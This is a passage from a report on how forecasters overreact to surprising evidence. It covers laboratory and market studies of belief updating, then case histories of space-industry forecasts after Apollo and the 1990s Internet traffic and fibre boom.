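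Card decks are artificial, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as events unfolded in an imaginary professional game. A basket that puts a team ahead changes its chance of winning only a little in the first quarter but a lot in the fourth. The fans knew this, but their estimates still moved too much in the first quarter and too little in the fourth. The shift from overreaction to underreaction came in the third quarter.

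In real betting and financial markets, nobody knows the correct probability at each moment, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property that any rational sequence of beliefs must have. They defined movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time, and the uncertainty of a probability p as p × (1 − p). If beliefs are rational, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. A belief that goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50% has a movement of 0.02, but its uncertainty hasn't fallen. A rational person's beliefs can sometimes move more than their uncertainty falls, but if this happens regularly, people are reacting to noise.

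They applied this test to over 5 million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events, and to about 20 years of daily prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices reveal what traders think the index will do by a given date. When that date was far off, traders' beliefs swung back and forth while their uncertainty hardly fell, so they were overreacting. In the last two weeks before it, their beliefs moved by the right amount or too little. Sports betting showed the same broad pattern.

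The market evidence is less direct than the experiments. Nobody can observe how weak the traders' evidence is, so time remaining serves as a proxy, and prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk. But markets involve real money and experienced participants, and the result agrees with the experiments, where the researchers knew exactly how strong the evidence was.

### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

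The strength of the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because people react differently to the same evidence depending on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told participants about an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, both with large random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the chance that the firm was good in one part of the experiment and forecast the next month's growth in another.

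The two questions have the same numerical answer. If a firm has a 67% chance of being good, its expected growth is 67% of 100 plus 33% of 0, which is 67. Both answers would be 67 if, for example, good and bad firms were equally common, growth within each kind had a standard deviation of 100, and the firm's growth that month was 120.

The same people underreacted more often than they overreacted when they judged the firm (61% of answers versus 24%), but overreacted more often when they forecast its growth (53% versus 40%).

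Fan and colleagues traced most of the gap to shortcuts. When people judged the firm, they left their estimate where it had started in 30% of answers. They did this less often in forecasts. Instead, 21% of forecasts were exactly 100 after a good month or 0 after a bad one, as if one month had removed all doubt about the firm, and another 12% repeated the latest figure. In the example above, the first shortcut gives 100 and the second gives 120, instead of 67.

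Difficulty with the arithmetic does not seem to be the cause. People could do the remaining calculation correctly when Fan and colleagues set it as a separate problem, but showing them their own estimates of the firm while they made the forecast had little effect. Fan and colleagues suggest that people rely on whichever number in front of them most resembles the answer they have to give. A growth figure resembles a growth forecast, but not a probability. The gap disappeared when the researchers reworded the forecasting question to weaken this resemblance.

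This helps explain why laboratory studies and surveys of forecasters had seemed to contradict each other. The laboratory studies mostly asked people to infer a hidden state, while the surveys asked for forecasts.

### Complexity and surprise

In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) offer another explanation of the contradiction, that laboratory tasks are too simple. They used the familiar bags of red and blue balls but varied the number of possible bags from 2 to 11. With two equally likely bags, people generally underreacted. With three, most overreacted. Each further increase, up to 11, raised both the share of people who overreacted and the size of the error.

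The proposed explanation has two stages. People can't attend to many possibilities at once, so they first concentrate on those that the evidence brings to mind, usually the most extreme. They then process the evidence imprecisely, which makes them react too little. People underreact overall when there are only two possibilities, but overreact when there are more because the effect of narrowed attention then outweighs that of imprecision.

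An example from Ba and colleagues shows why the number of possibilities matters. An asset is either good, with a 70% chance of rising each period, or bad, with a 30% chance. If both are equally likely and the price rises, the chance of a rise in the next period goes from 50% to 58%. Now add three intermediate kinds of asset, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and make all five equally likely. After a rise, the chance of another is now only 54%, because most assets are neither very good nor very bad. But people who see a price rise still think mainly of the good asset, so they overestimate the chance of another rise.

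Ba and colleagues also varied how expected the evidence was. Even with only two bags, when one was more likely from the start, people overreacted to a draw that pointed towards the other and underreacted to a draw that fitted what they already believed. Like Augenblick and colleagues, they found more overreaction to noisier evidence.

### What this implies for a technology forecast

Someone who forecasts an industry's size 20 years ahead, just after a striking success, faces nearly all the conditions under which people overreact. The horizon is long, the forecaster is predicting an outcome, and the success was a surprise. Many futures are possible, from failure to transformation, and the success naturally brings the most extreme one to mind.

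The strength of evidence depends on the claim. The Picturephone exhibit of 1964 was excellent evidence that the device was possible, but weak evidence about how many people would pay for one by 1985. If people give such evidence the same moderate weight for both claims, they will be too slow to accept that a technology works and too quick to believe that everybody will use it.

The same rule predicts that people underreact to strong evidence. Decades of steady improvement in computer chips are much stronger evidence about next year's chips than one impressive launch is about a new industry, so forecasters may well give a long trend too little weight. This fits Schnaars's observation that even boastful forecasts about computers came true.

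Consulting more forecasters may not reduce overreaction. When each person in Duffy's experiment had a private hint, individuals overreacted but their average forecast underreacted. When everyone saw the same numbers, the average was no more cautious than the individuals. Experts who have all watched the same Moon landing are closer to the second situation, although each may know things about engines or budgets that the others don't.

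### Limits of the experiments

None of these studies involves an invention, and they differ from technology forecasting in other ways too. In Afrouzi's and Duffy's experiments, the numbers fluctuated around a fixed average or wandered without direction, with no growth trend. A technology forecaster usually has to judge whether growth will continue or reach a ceiling. Afrouzi and colleagues list ten earlier forecasting experiments in their appendix, and only one, with 77 participants, used a series that grew exponentially.

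The processes were also designed to be stable. Outside the laboratory, an unusual value is sometimes the first sign that the rules have changed, and a person who gives it extra weight may be following a habit that usually works. The MIT students overreacted even after being told that the process was fixed, so suspicion of change can't fully explain the overreaction. But nobody can assure a forecaster that the process behind a new technology is fixed, so some of what counts as an error in the laboratory could be good judgment elsewhere.

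In the experiments, it was nearly always obvious which way the evidence pointed, as when a spade favoured the green deck. Evidence about technology is often harder to read, since a failed trial may mean that a method doesn't work or that its developers have found the last fault. Augenblick and colleagues say that their explanation may not apply when people are unsure which way evidence points, or when they ignore weak evidence. Ba and colleagues predict underreaction in some complex settings where the evidence doesn't rank the possibilities from worse to better.

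Participants also got quick feedback. Those in Afrouzi's experiment saw the next value within seconds, 40 times in a row, while someone forecasting 20 years ahead may never learn the result. Real forecasters might do worse than the participants if feedback corrected some overreaction, or better if the speed of the task encouraged careless answers. The sizes of the errors are therefore a poor guide to how much to correct real forecasts. The implied persistence of 0.45, where the true value was 0, comes from people who looked at a graph for about seven minutes, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for a panel of engineers who spend months on a report.

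## Case history: space industry after Apollo

NASA and its advisers produced many long reports of this kind in the fifteen years after Apollo. The originals survive, so readers can check what each forecaster expected and why.

On 15 September 1969, eight weeks after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew, gave President Nixon a plan for the coming decades. *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) described the landing as "a beginning" and proposed a space station for 6 to 12 people, a larger base in orbit for 50 to 100, a station circling the Moon, possibly a base on its surface, and a reusable shuttle that would fly to orbit much as an airliner flies between cities. Under the plan, astronauts could leave for Mars as early as 1981. By NASA's later account, its internal proposals that July had included a lunar base by 1976.

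The committee reasoned that because NASA had shown with Apollo that it could run a huge project, it could land people on Mars within 15 years. This was reasonable as a claim about engineering, but the dates depended on money. In the most ambitious option the committee thought affordable, NASA's budget would rise from $4 billion a year to between $8 billion and $10 billion by 1980. Two slower options would keep the budget level for two years and then raise it to $5.7 billion in 1976.

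NASA's spending had already dropped in three years from a peak of almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and its workforce had shrunk from 420,000 to 190,000. The committee explained that for the short term "the race with the Soviets has been won", and that the public frustration over Soviet successes that had helped to sell the Moon landing in 1961 was gone. It still based its forecast on NASA's achievement rather than on the budget trend, which pointed to further cuts.

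Within months, the White House budget office cut more than $1 billion and NASA gave up the space base, the lunar stations and the Mars flight, according to *Colonies in Space*. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the programme, records that the same office proposed in May 1971 to limit NASA to $3.2 billion a year for five years. The committee had thought that a budget of $2 billion to $3 billion would mean ending human spaceflight.

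The committee offered several options and left the choice to Nixon. It rejected the fastest programme as unaffordable and said the date of a Mars flight could slip. The plan was partly a request for money, so its missed dates are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem.

### The Shuttle in numbers

The Space Shuttle survived the cuts, and nearly every later forecast depended on it. A reusable vehicle costs more to develop than a throwaway rocket but should cost less to fly, so it saves money only if it flies often. NASA hired Mathematica, a research firm, to work out how often.

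Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) found in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* that, at a 10% interest rate, about 500 flights between 1978 and 1990 would justify spending $12.8 billion on development. NASA's preferred design in 1971 was expected to cost exactly that, so at 500 flights it would only break even. NASA then switched to a partly reusable design, which it expected to develop for $5.5 billion.

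Heiss and Morgenstern first assumed 736 Shuttle flights, and later 514 or 624. They defended these totals by citing the 1960s, when the United States averaged the equivalent of 61 Shuttle flights a year and the Soviet Union 65. This was close to a no-change forecast of space activity, but its baseline was the decade of the space race. They stated that the Shuttle would pay for itself if the country meant to keep flying at that rate. They expected most of the savings to come from bringing satellites back to Earth for repair and reuse, and less from cheaper launches.

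Estimates of the shuttle's cost per flight kept rising. In 1969 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, set a goal that implied $1 million to $2.5 million a flight, according to *The Space Shuttle Decision*. NASA's planning figure in 1971 was $10.5 million. *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, a 1976 MIT study, put the figure at $19 million in 1977 dollars and attributed the whole rise to inflation of 10.4% a year. American consumer prices rose by only about 7% a year then, so part of the increase was probably real. By 1985 NASA was telling Congress that a launch cost about $150 million, according to *Government Obstacles to the Commercial Use of Space* (Copulos, 1985).

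The table converts these figures to 2010 dollars using consumer prices.

| Date of estimate | Flights | Cost per flight, as quoted | Cost in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | no figure | $1–2.5 million | $6–15 million |
| 1971–72 | 736, then 514 or 624, by 1990 | $10.5 million | $57 million |
| 1976 | 582 in 1980–1990 | $17.2 million | $66 million |
| 1985 | 227 scheduled | $150 million | $300 million |
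| Outcome | 38 by the end of 1990, 135 by 2011 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) quotes the policy scholar Roger Pielke, who put the whole programme at about $200 billion. An average cost per flight based on that total includes development, which the earlier figures leave out. Pielke recalled that in the early 1970s NASA had talked of 48 flights a year at about $15 million for each additional flight. The Shuttle averaged about four flights a year and peaked at nine in 1985.

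Much of the Shuttle's excess cost per flight came from flying less often than forecast. If NASA would have spent the same $200 billion however often the Shuttle flew, 48 flights a year for thirty years would have cost about $140 million each. The actual figure would have been higher because some spending rose with the number of flights, but NASA had to pay a large standing workforce even in years with few flights. The cost and flight forecasts therefore depended on each other, since NASA needed many flights to lower prices and low prices to attract enough customers.

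### Forecasts that depended on the Shuttle

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed space colonies for 10,000 or more people. He wanted to build them from lunar soil, because lifting material from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy of lifting it from Earth. An electromagnetic track on the Moon would throw the soil into space, where workers would turn it into metal and glass. O'Neill thought construction could begin as early as 1980 to 1982, when the Shuttle came into service.

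In 1974 O'Neill put the cost of a first space colony at $33 billion, less than Apollo had cost. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated $200 billion in January 1975 and $140 billion that April. The estimates differed partly because O'Neill assumed power plants weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt, while Marshall assumed 100. O'Neill also left out the cost of crew rotation.

He valued the colony's products at what it would cost to launch similar goods from Earth, between $40 billion and $160 billion a year. This valuation only makes sense for goods that somebody wants in high orbit. The best candidate was the solar power satellite, which would collect sunlight and beam the energy to the ground. NASA (1976) outlined programmes in which such satellites would supply 10% to 30% of American electricity, starting in the 1990s.

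*Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, a chapter of NASA's 1975 summer study, set out a 22-year schedule for building a space colony of 10,000 people. The planners assumed that the Shuttle would carry cargo to low orbit for $440 a kilogram and a larger rocket for $200, in 1975 dollars. Nobody built the larger rocket. At $1.5 billion a flight, a fully loaded Shuttle cost about $51,000 a kilogram in 2010 dollars, nearly thirty times the assumed $440 after adjusting for inflation.

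An error anywhere near that size would have made the colony uneconomic. *Space Settlements* estimated its benefits at only 1.02 times its costs at a 10% interest rate, so a cost overrun of slightly more than 2% would have pushed costs above benefits.

The MIT design carried the dependence further by applying Wright's law, with the average cost per flight falling by 20% each time the total number of flights doubled. It worked backwards from NASA's average of $17.2 million over 582 flights to a first flight costing $89.7 million. The colony needed 1,764 more flights, making 2,346 in all, for which the formula gives an average of about $11 million.

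By this reasoning, a more ambitious plan makes every flight cheaper. But for the 135 flights that took place, the formula gives only about $27 million per flight, while the actual average was roughly $390 million in 1976 dollars. Much of that gap is development and vehicle purchases, which the formula was meant to exclude, but it also ignores the standing costs of a fleet that seldom flies.

Two studies that NASA commissioned on "space industrialisation" finished in 1978. One came from Rockwell, which was building the Shuttle's orbiters. *Large Scale Human Benefits from the Industrialization of Space* (Gould, 1978) describes how Gould's Rockwell team collected about 200 ideas for using space and tried to cut them to 25. The team found thinking up new ideas "easier (and more fun)" than narrowing the list, and about 50 survived, including mirrors to light cities at night, solar power in the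 1990s, and a hotel in orbit.

Gould's main example was urokinase, an enzyme that dissolves blood clots. At the time, producers extracted it from urine, and one treatment took more than a ton. Experiments on Apollo and Skylab, NASA's first space station, suggested that the kidney cells that make the enzyme were easier to separate in orbit, where convection currents don't disturb the fluid. Gould concluded from this that mass production might be possible by the mid-1980s and could satisfy the whole market by 1995. The few experiments were decent evidence that the separation worked but little evidence about the market. In laboratory studies, this combination leads people to overreact.

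NASA paid $198,962 for the other study, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Space Industrialization* (1978). The trade newsletter Foundation Report (1978) printed findings that appear to come from it, predicting that a few billion dollars invested in the 1980s would return hundreds of billions in tax revenue and create millions of jobs within twenty years.

Another round of forecasts followed in November 1984, after the crew of the Shuttle *Discovery* retrieved two stranded satellites. Within days, Copulos (1984) treated the rescue as a major step towards commerce in space in *Enterprise in Orbit*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He cited the Center for Space Policy, which expected seven products and services to add $65.3 billion to the American economy by 2000, and Rockwell, which expected three products to earn as much as $30 billion a year by the mid-1990s. He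 wrote that permanent colonies would "almost surely" exist by the end of the 1990s.

Four months later Copulos raised the total to more than $200 billion a year by the end of the century, and to between $500 billion and $1 trillion by 2010. He had built a model from the growth of cars, aviation, computers and nuclear power. All four had become large industries, so he had assumed the success that the model was meant to predict. In 1992 the entire American commercial space industry, mostly satellites and launches, had revenues of about $5 billion. In 2002 *Market Opportunities in Space*, from the US government's Office of Space Commercialization, still described hotels and factories in orbit as the promises of visionaries.

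### Why the industry did not appear

The end of the political race was enough to stop the Mars plan. The purpose of the race was to land on the Moon, so the success that inspired the forecasts also removed the reason for the spending. NASA's budget had risen far above its normal level and was falling back, while the planners treated the peak as a starting point.

High launch costs explain the failure of the colonies and the solar power satellites, which needed thousands of flights, better than they explain the failure of orbital medicines. A kilogram of a potent drug holds thousands of doses, so even at Shuttle prices transport would have added little to the cost of each dose, although the manufacturing equipment also had to be launched.

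Plans to make medicines in orbit failed mainly because methods on Earth improved. Rockwell's list of products to make in orbit included human insulin, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. In 1987 they approved a clot-dissolving protein made by modified cells. Johnson & Johnson had joined the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas in a project to purify a hormone on the Shuttle, but it left in 1985 to pursue a genetically engineered version. Forecasters had compared future orbital factories with the ground-based methods of their own time. Gould warned that power from space would face competition from nuclear reactors on the ground, but he gave no such warning about urokinase.

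It is harder to say how much of this was overreaction. Most of the forecasts took their launch costs from the same NASA estimates, so they are closer to one repeated mistake than to many separate ones. In 1973 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined these estimates and the 581 flights then planned. Later forecasters mostly adopted NASA's numbers.

The forecasters' interests may also explain their predictions. NASA wanted a budget, Rockwell wanted orders for Shuttles, and Copulos wanted the government to leave space to private firms. The Foundation Report's *Space Industrialization Study Results Released* (1978) recommended the two industrialisation studies as a way to convince investors. These documents can't show whether the forecasters believed their own numbers.

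Forecasters who were not promoting the Shuttle could also be badly wrong. In 1974 Peter James, an intelligence analyst, predicted that the Soviet Union would fill orbit with satellites and weapons by the early 1980s, with its own shuttle fleet in service from 1976. The Space Review's *Space war and Futurehype* attributes his error to extrapolating from thin evidence about Soviet programmes and assuming that every technology would work as expected. Fear, rather than hope, can drive this kind of forecast, though James also had a book to sell.

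Like any famous failure, this case can't show how often such forecasts come true. It is better evidence of how they go wrong, because the surviving documents show that the forecasts for colonies, power satellites and factories all assumed a flight rate that was never reached.

### What succeeded

Communications satellites were already a business. Heiss, who had led the Shuttle analysis, estimated in *Economic Opportunities of Space Enterprise in the Next Decades* (1978) that they earned about $500 million a year and would earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion by the mid-1980s. Michaud put the global satellite market at about $4 billion in 1985. Adjusting for inflation raises Heiss's range to roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, so the forecast was about right or slightly low, though the two figures may cover different things.

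Heiss's forecast started from measured revenue and did not rely on the huge orbital structures that he hoped the Shuttle would make possible. Communications satellites also had a physical advantage over orbital factories. After launch, they deliver only signals, which weigh nothing, while a factory has to receive raw materials and send goods back.

Gould correctly predicted many of the services people would want. He described pocket telephones at 20 cents a call, electronic mail, television broadcast directly to homes, and people working from home through a computer terminal. But he expected a 30-tonne satellite assembled in orbit to carry the telephone calls, and companies built networks of ground antennas instead. People got most of the services without the space industry he thought they required.

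Launch costs did eventually fall. SpaceX first landed the main stage of its Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and first reused one in 2017. In 2022 it passed 48 flights a year, the rate NASA had promised for the Shuttle, and in 2025 it launched the Falcon 9 about 165 times.

In 2024 SpaceX listed a Falcon 9 launch at about $70 million, or roughly $4,000 a kilogram with the heaviest payload that still allows the first stage to return. The Shuttle's average cost per kilogram was more than ten times as high, but that includes development. Excluding development, NASA put a Shuttle mission at about $450 million, which is about five times as much per kilogram as the Falcon 9.

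The fall in cost confirms the claim that reusable rockets can be cheap if they fly often, though it came about forty years later than predicted. About two thirds of SpaceX's launches carry satellites for Starlink, its own Internet service, which had more than 8 million customers by late 2025. SpaceX escaped the Shuttle's circular problem partly by becoming its own main customer, launching satellites for communications.

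Cheaper launches have not yet produced the other industries. Nobody has built a colony or a commercial solar power satellite, and manufacturing in orbit remains tiny. This supports the view that demand was missing as well as cheap transport, but it isn't a full test, because launches still cost more than the colony planners assumed. The summer study's figure for its main cargo rocket was $200 a kilogram, about $1,200 in today's money, and the Falcon 9 costs more than three times that. Space tourism has also been slow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Where are all the space hotels?* counted ten consecutive years in which Virgin Galactic predicted that it would carry tourists "next year". The company began doing so in 2023, on short flights that do not reach orbit.

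### Current forecasts

The best-known current forecasts start from existing sales. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, estimated in 2025 that the world's space economy was worth $613 billion in 2024 and could reach $1 trillion by 2032. That would require growth of about 6% a year, a little less than the 8% the foundation reported for 2024. The forecast extends an existing trend by eight years, and it has far better support than a forecast of $65 billion for products that nobody had yet sold.

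In 2024, the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm McKinsey made a more ambitious forecast, that the space economy would grow from $630 billion in 2023 to $1.8 trillion in 2035. More than half of the 2035 figure comes from businesses outside the space industry that use satellite signals, such as ride-hailing apps. The forecast could come true with very little new activity in orbit, so its success would be little evidence of progress in orbital factories or tourism.

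Other forecasts look more like those of the 1970s. In February 2026 Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, predicted that within two to three years space would be the cheapest place to run the computers that AI needs. Like the argument for solar power satellites, his relies on the nearly continuous sunlight in orbit. It also depends on a launch price that no rocket has yet reached, and on Starship, a much larger reusable rocket that SpaceX has been testing since 2023. Data centres on the ground will also go on improving, as insulin production did. But the product would be information, as with communications satellites, so nothing would have to be brought back to Earth. Musk also gave a date, so the forecast can be checked in early 2029.

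## Case history: the Internet boom of the 1990s

Unlike the space industry that forecasters expected after Apollo, the Internet did appear, and within 25 years billions of people were using it. Yet many of its early investors lost nearly everything. The main index of the Nasdaq, the exchange that listed most of the new technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002.

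### A number that was nearly true for two years

In 1997 the software company Inktomi published a white paper in which Mike O'Dell estimated that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. O'Dell was chief scientist at UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the largest Internet backbones, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities. The US Commerce Department repeated his figure in April 1998 in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, which credited it to UUNET in one chapter but stated it as fact in the introduction. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". According to Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal report, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, WorldCom was the only source for the government's versions.

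Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, two researchers at AT&T, looked for actual traffic records. Their paper *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), which came out six months after the Commerce Department's report, put growth at about 100% a year, or one doubling a year instead of three or four. Their later paper *Growth of the Internet* (2001) gives precise figures for the years up to 1994, when the National Science Foundation ran the main backbone. Few companies published traffic data after that, so the later figures are estimates with wide ranges. The paper puts American backbone traffic at 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes (trillions of bytes) a month at the end of 1997.

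The table shows where three years of growth from 3,000 terabytes would lead at different rates.

| Growth rate | Multiple after one year | Multiple after three years | Terabytes a month, end of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.6 | about 2,000 | about 6 million |
| Tripling every year | 3 | 27 | 81,000 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 8 | 24,000 |
| Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate | – | 5 to 14 | 20,000 to 35,000 |

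The tripling rate comes from RHK, a consulting firm. It was among the higher serious estimates but still far below the popular figure, which was too high by a factor of more than 200 after three years.

Simple arithmetic could have shown that Internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that doubling at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by nearly 17 million. Each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most of them had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

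UUNET's claim had a basis, but the company treated growth in the two most unusual years on record as the trend. Traffic grew from 16.3 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling roughly every 112 days. Web browsers and flat-rate pricing had just turned a tool for academics into a consumer service, a change that could happen only once. Traffic had doubled every year before the jump, and it returned to that rate afterwards. Applying the old rate to the level at the end of 1996 would have produced a forecast of about 12,000 terabytes a month for the end of 1999, within the estimated range of 10,000 to 16,000. Farmer and Lafond's cost model has the same pattern, in which a surprise shifts the level permanently but should hardly change the expected rate.

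### Why nobody corrected it

WorldCom's defence was that the number described its network's capacity, not its traffic. Some evidence supports this. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reports that O'Dell's slides for a talk in May 2000 showed UUNET's domestic capacity growing about sevenfold a year between 1997 and 1999. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. But the defence doesn't explain why Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post in September 2000 that Internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years, which would be a millionfold increase.

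In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they had believed during the boom, and summarised their answers. People who had joined the industry late or worked for small providers tended to take the claim about traffic growth seriously. Some had seen their own traffic grow very quickly, and one recalled a thousandfold increase in two years. Veterans of the large networks had concluded by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they said nothing in public. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders, and others found the number useful when they asked for money.

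At the end of 2000, AT&T's Internet division was telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year. It hadn't heard of Coffman and Odlyzko's work at the same company. Odlyzko met with its managers and persuaded them that traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so its market share was rising. Yet many at the meeting seemed disappointed, because saying that AT&T was losing market share had been a good way to get resources from head office.

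### The fibre

Odlyzko estimated that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, American companies increased their long-distance fibre mileage about fivefold. Over the same four years, new equipment that sends data down one fibre in many colours of light raised the potential capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

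The fourfold figure follows from each use's share of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997 and its growth rate. The Internet used only about 10%, and its traffic was doubling each year. Telephone calls used 45% and grew 10% a year, and private business lines used the other 45% and grew 40% a year. If total bandwidth starts at 100, then after four years at these rates calls need 66, private lines 173 and the Internet 160, for a total of 399.

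If Internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as was falsely claimed, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in four years, and the Internet alone would have needed 2,500 times the bandwidth of the whole 1997 network. An investor who believed the claim would have worried that a 500-fold expansion was too small. In 2000, James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand.

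By 2002 companies were using 2.7% of the installed fibre, according to figures Dreazen took from the research firm Telegeography. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of two years, and most of the long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

It is less clear how much of this the false number caused. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom can be understood only in light of new technology and regulation. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that companies overbuilt only if one counts the routes they swapped with or leased from each other, as well as the cable they laid. Odlyzko's own figures are consistent with this, since fibre mileage rose fivefold, not far above the fourfold rise in demand. Most of the glut came from the equipment, which improved faster than almost anyone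 had planned for.

The 2.7% figure also exaggerates the waste. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* points out that people confused the share of capacity in use, about 3%, with the share of fibre that companies had switched on, which Merrill Lynch put at 35%. A new network is supposed to be mostly empty, because companies lay spare fibre to avoid digging up the road again. But some of the cable was wasted. Odlyzko's impression in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (2023) is that much of it never carried any data because better fibre came on the market, although carriers reused some of the empty pipes they had laid beside it.

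So the false growth figure probably had more effect on fundraising than on network construction. Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, later told Dreazen that the markets had believed it "lock, stock and barrel". He had repeated it himself in a book, writing that data traffic doubled every 90 days in 1999.

### "The Long Boom"

The most famous forecast of the period was "The Long Boom," by the futurist Peter Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden, which the technology magazine *Wired* published in July 1997. It described 25 years of prosperity, driven by new technology and open markets, that would spread to the whole world. The Commerce Department's 1998 report mentioned the idea in the same introduction as the traffic claim.

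In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf revisits Schwartz and Leyden's forecasts. They expected Russia to have the foundations of a solid economy by about 2005, with little reason to fear a reversal. They also expected rich Americans to become more generous, governments to welcome skilled immigrants, and people to reach Mars by 2020. Karpf judges these forecasts harshly, but one that he lists as hard to read today did well at first. Schwartz and Leyden thought a strong economy would end the US government's deficit by about 2000, and the government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001.

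A sidebar listed ten things that could cut the boom short, including a kleptocracy in Russia, an uncontrollable plague, tension between China and the United States, and disappointing new technologies. People still share the list on social media as an uncanny prophecy, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it is genuine. But Schwartz and Leyden gave no probabilities for the ten dangers and, by Karpf's account, hardly mentioned them in the article. They presented the article as a scenario, one possible future, which Karpf calls a prediction with built-in deniability.

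Reviewers disagreed about the 1999 book version. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom* found the vision "compelling and achievable", while Publishers Weekly's review, *The Long Boom*, compared its optimism with that of *Dow 36,000*, a book that predicted share prices would more than triple. Opinions were still divided in 2022. Dunn's *The end of the Long Boom* called the central idea "a smug neoliberal fantasy", while Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* reported that Schwartz still believed in it.

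Leyden concedes that all ten dangers arrived in some form, but says the main story held anyway, since Internet users grew from 25 million to 4 billion and 800 million Chinese people left extreme poverty. Critics tend to skip these large gains, but the gains don't vindicate the original article, which described the ten dangers as things that could end the boom. If all ten happened, Schwartz and Leyden were wrong either about the boom lasting or about what it depended on.

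### The opposite error

Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had tracked down a computer hacker and written a popular book about it, knew the Internet well. In 1995 he published a book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, and a *Newsweek* article headlined "The Internet? Bah!" He argued that few people would shop online, because buyers wanted to handle goods and talk to a salesperson, and there was no safe way to pay. He also thought that no online database would replace the daily newspaper.

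Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995. Quartz, in a review of 25 forecasts from the mid-1990s, judges that Stoll treated the Internet of 1995 as a finished product. In this report's terms, he made a no-change forecast about something changing very fast. The lack of secure payment was a real obstacle, but many companies stood to make money by removing it. Stoll later called his mistake a "howler".

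Quartz is a little unfair in saying that all of Stoll's claims failed. He wrote that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and Quartz itself notes that online learning did not replace classrooms. He was also right that the Internet would be full of unreliable information, but wrong to conclude that this would keep people away.

Stoll's 1995 forecast shows that doubt is not always the safe option. Over the next five years the number of Internet users rose to about 360 million, and anyone who believed him would have been further from the truth than most readers of *Wired*.

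### Share analysts

Famous articles can't show how common overexpectation was, but share analysts' forecasts provide a much larger record. These analysts work mostly for banks and brokers, and many publish forecasts of the annual growth in a company's operating earnings over the next three to five years. In *The Naive Extrapolation Hypothesis and the Rosy-Gloomy Forecasts*, Barmpoutis (2014) compared such forecasts for American companies with their actual operating income four years later. The data run from 1981 to 2011, so they include years before and after the boom.

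He sorted the companies into five groups by their ratio of book value (what the company is worth in its accounts) to market value. Companies with a low ratio are called growth firms because investors are paying for expected growth, though these firms have often grown fast already. Companies with a high ratio, which the market rates poorly, are called value firms.

| Group | Median overestimate of income after four years |
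|---|---|
| Growth firms | 21% |
| Second group | 14.5% |
| Middle group | 6.9% |
| Fourth group | 3.7% |
| Value firms | 1.26% |

Analysts overestimated more than half the companies in every group. For growth firms, the median error was only 6% after two years, but it more than tripled by the fourth year.

Analysts correctly expected growth firms to grow faster than value firms, but they overestimated the difference. They typically forecast growth of 20% a year for growth firms and about 10.7% for value firms. Combining those forecasts with the forecast errors suggests that growth firms actually grew by about 14% and value firms by about 10%, a gap less than half as large as analysts had expected. These estimates are rough because they mix medians from different distributions.

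Short-term forecasts show a different pattern. Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis found that forecasts of earnings per share made at the start of the year were most optimistic for value firms, and Barmpoutis got the same result with newer data. He suspects that analysts like to forecast a profit, and one above last year's, which makes their forecasts for struggling companies too optimistic.

Analysts' optimism about different kinds of companies also rose and fell together. Their forecasts followed companies' average performance in the previous year, and seemed to rise when many companies were going public. This fits a shared mood better than separate judgments about thousands of businesses. The mood may not have been sincere, though, because an analyst whose bank sells shares has reasons to sound hopeful.

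### Were the prices irrational?

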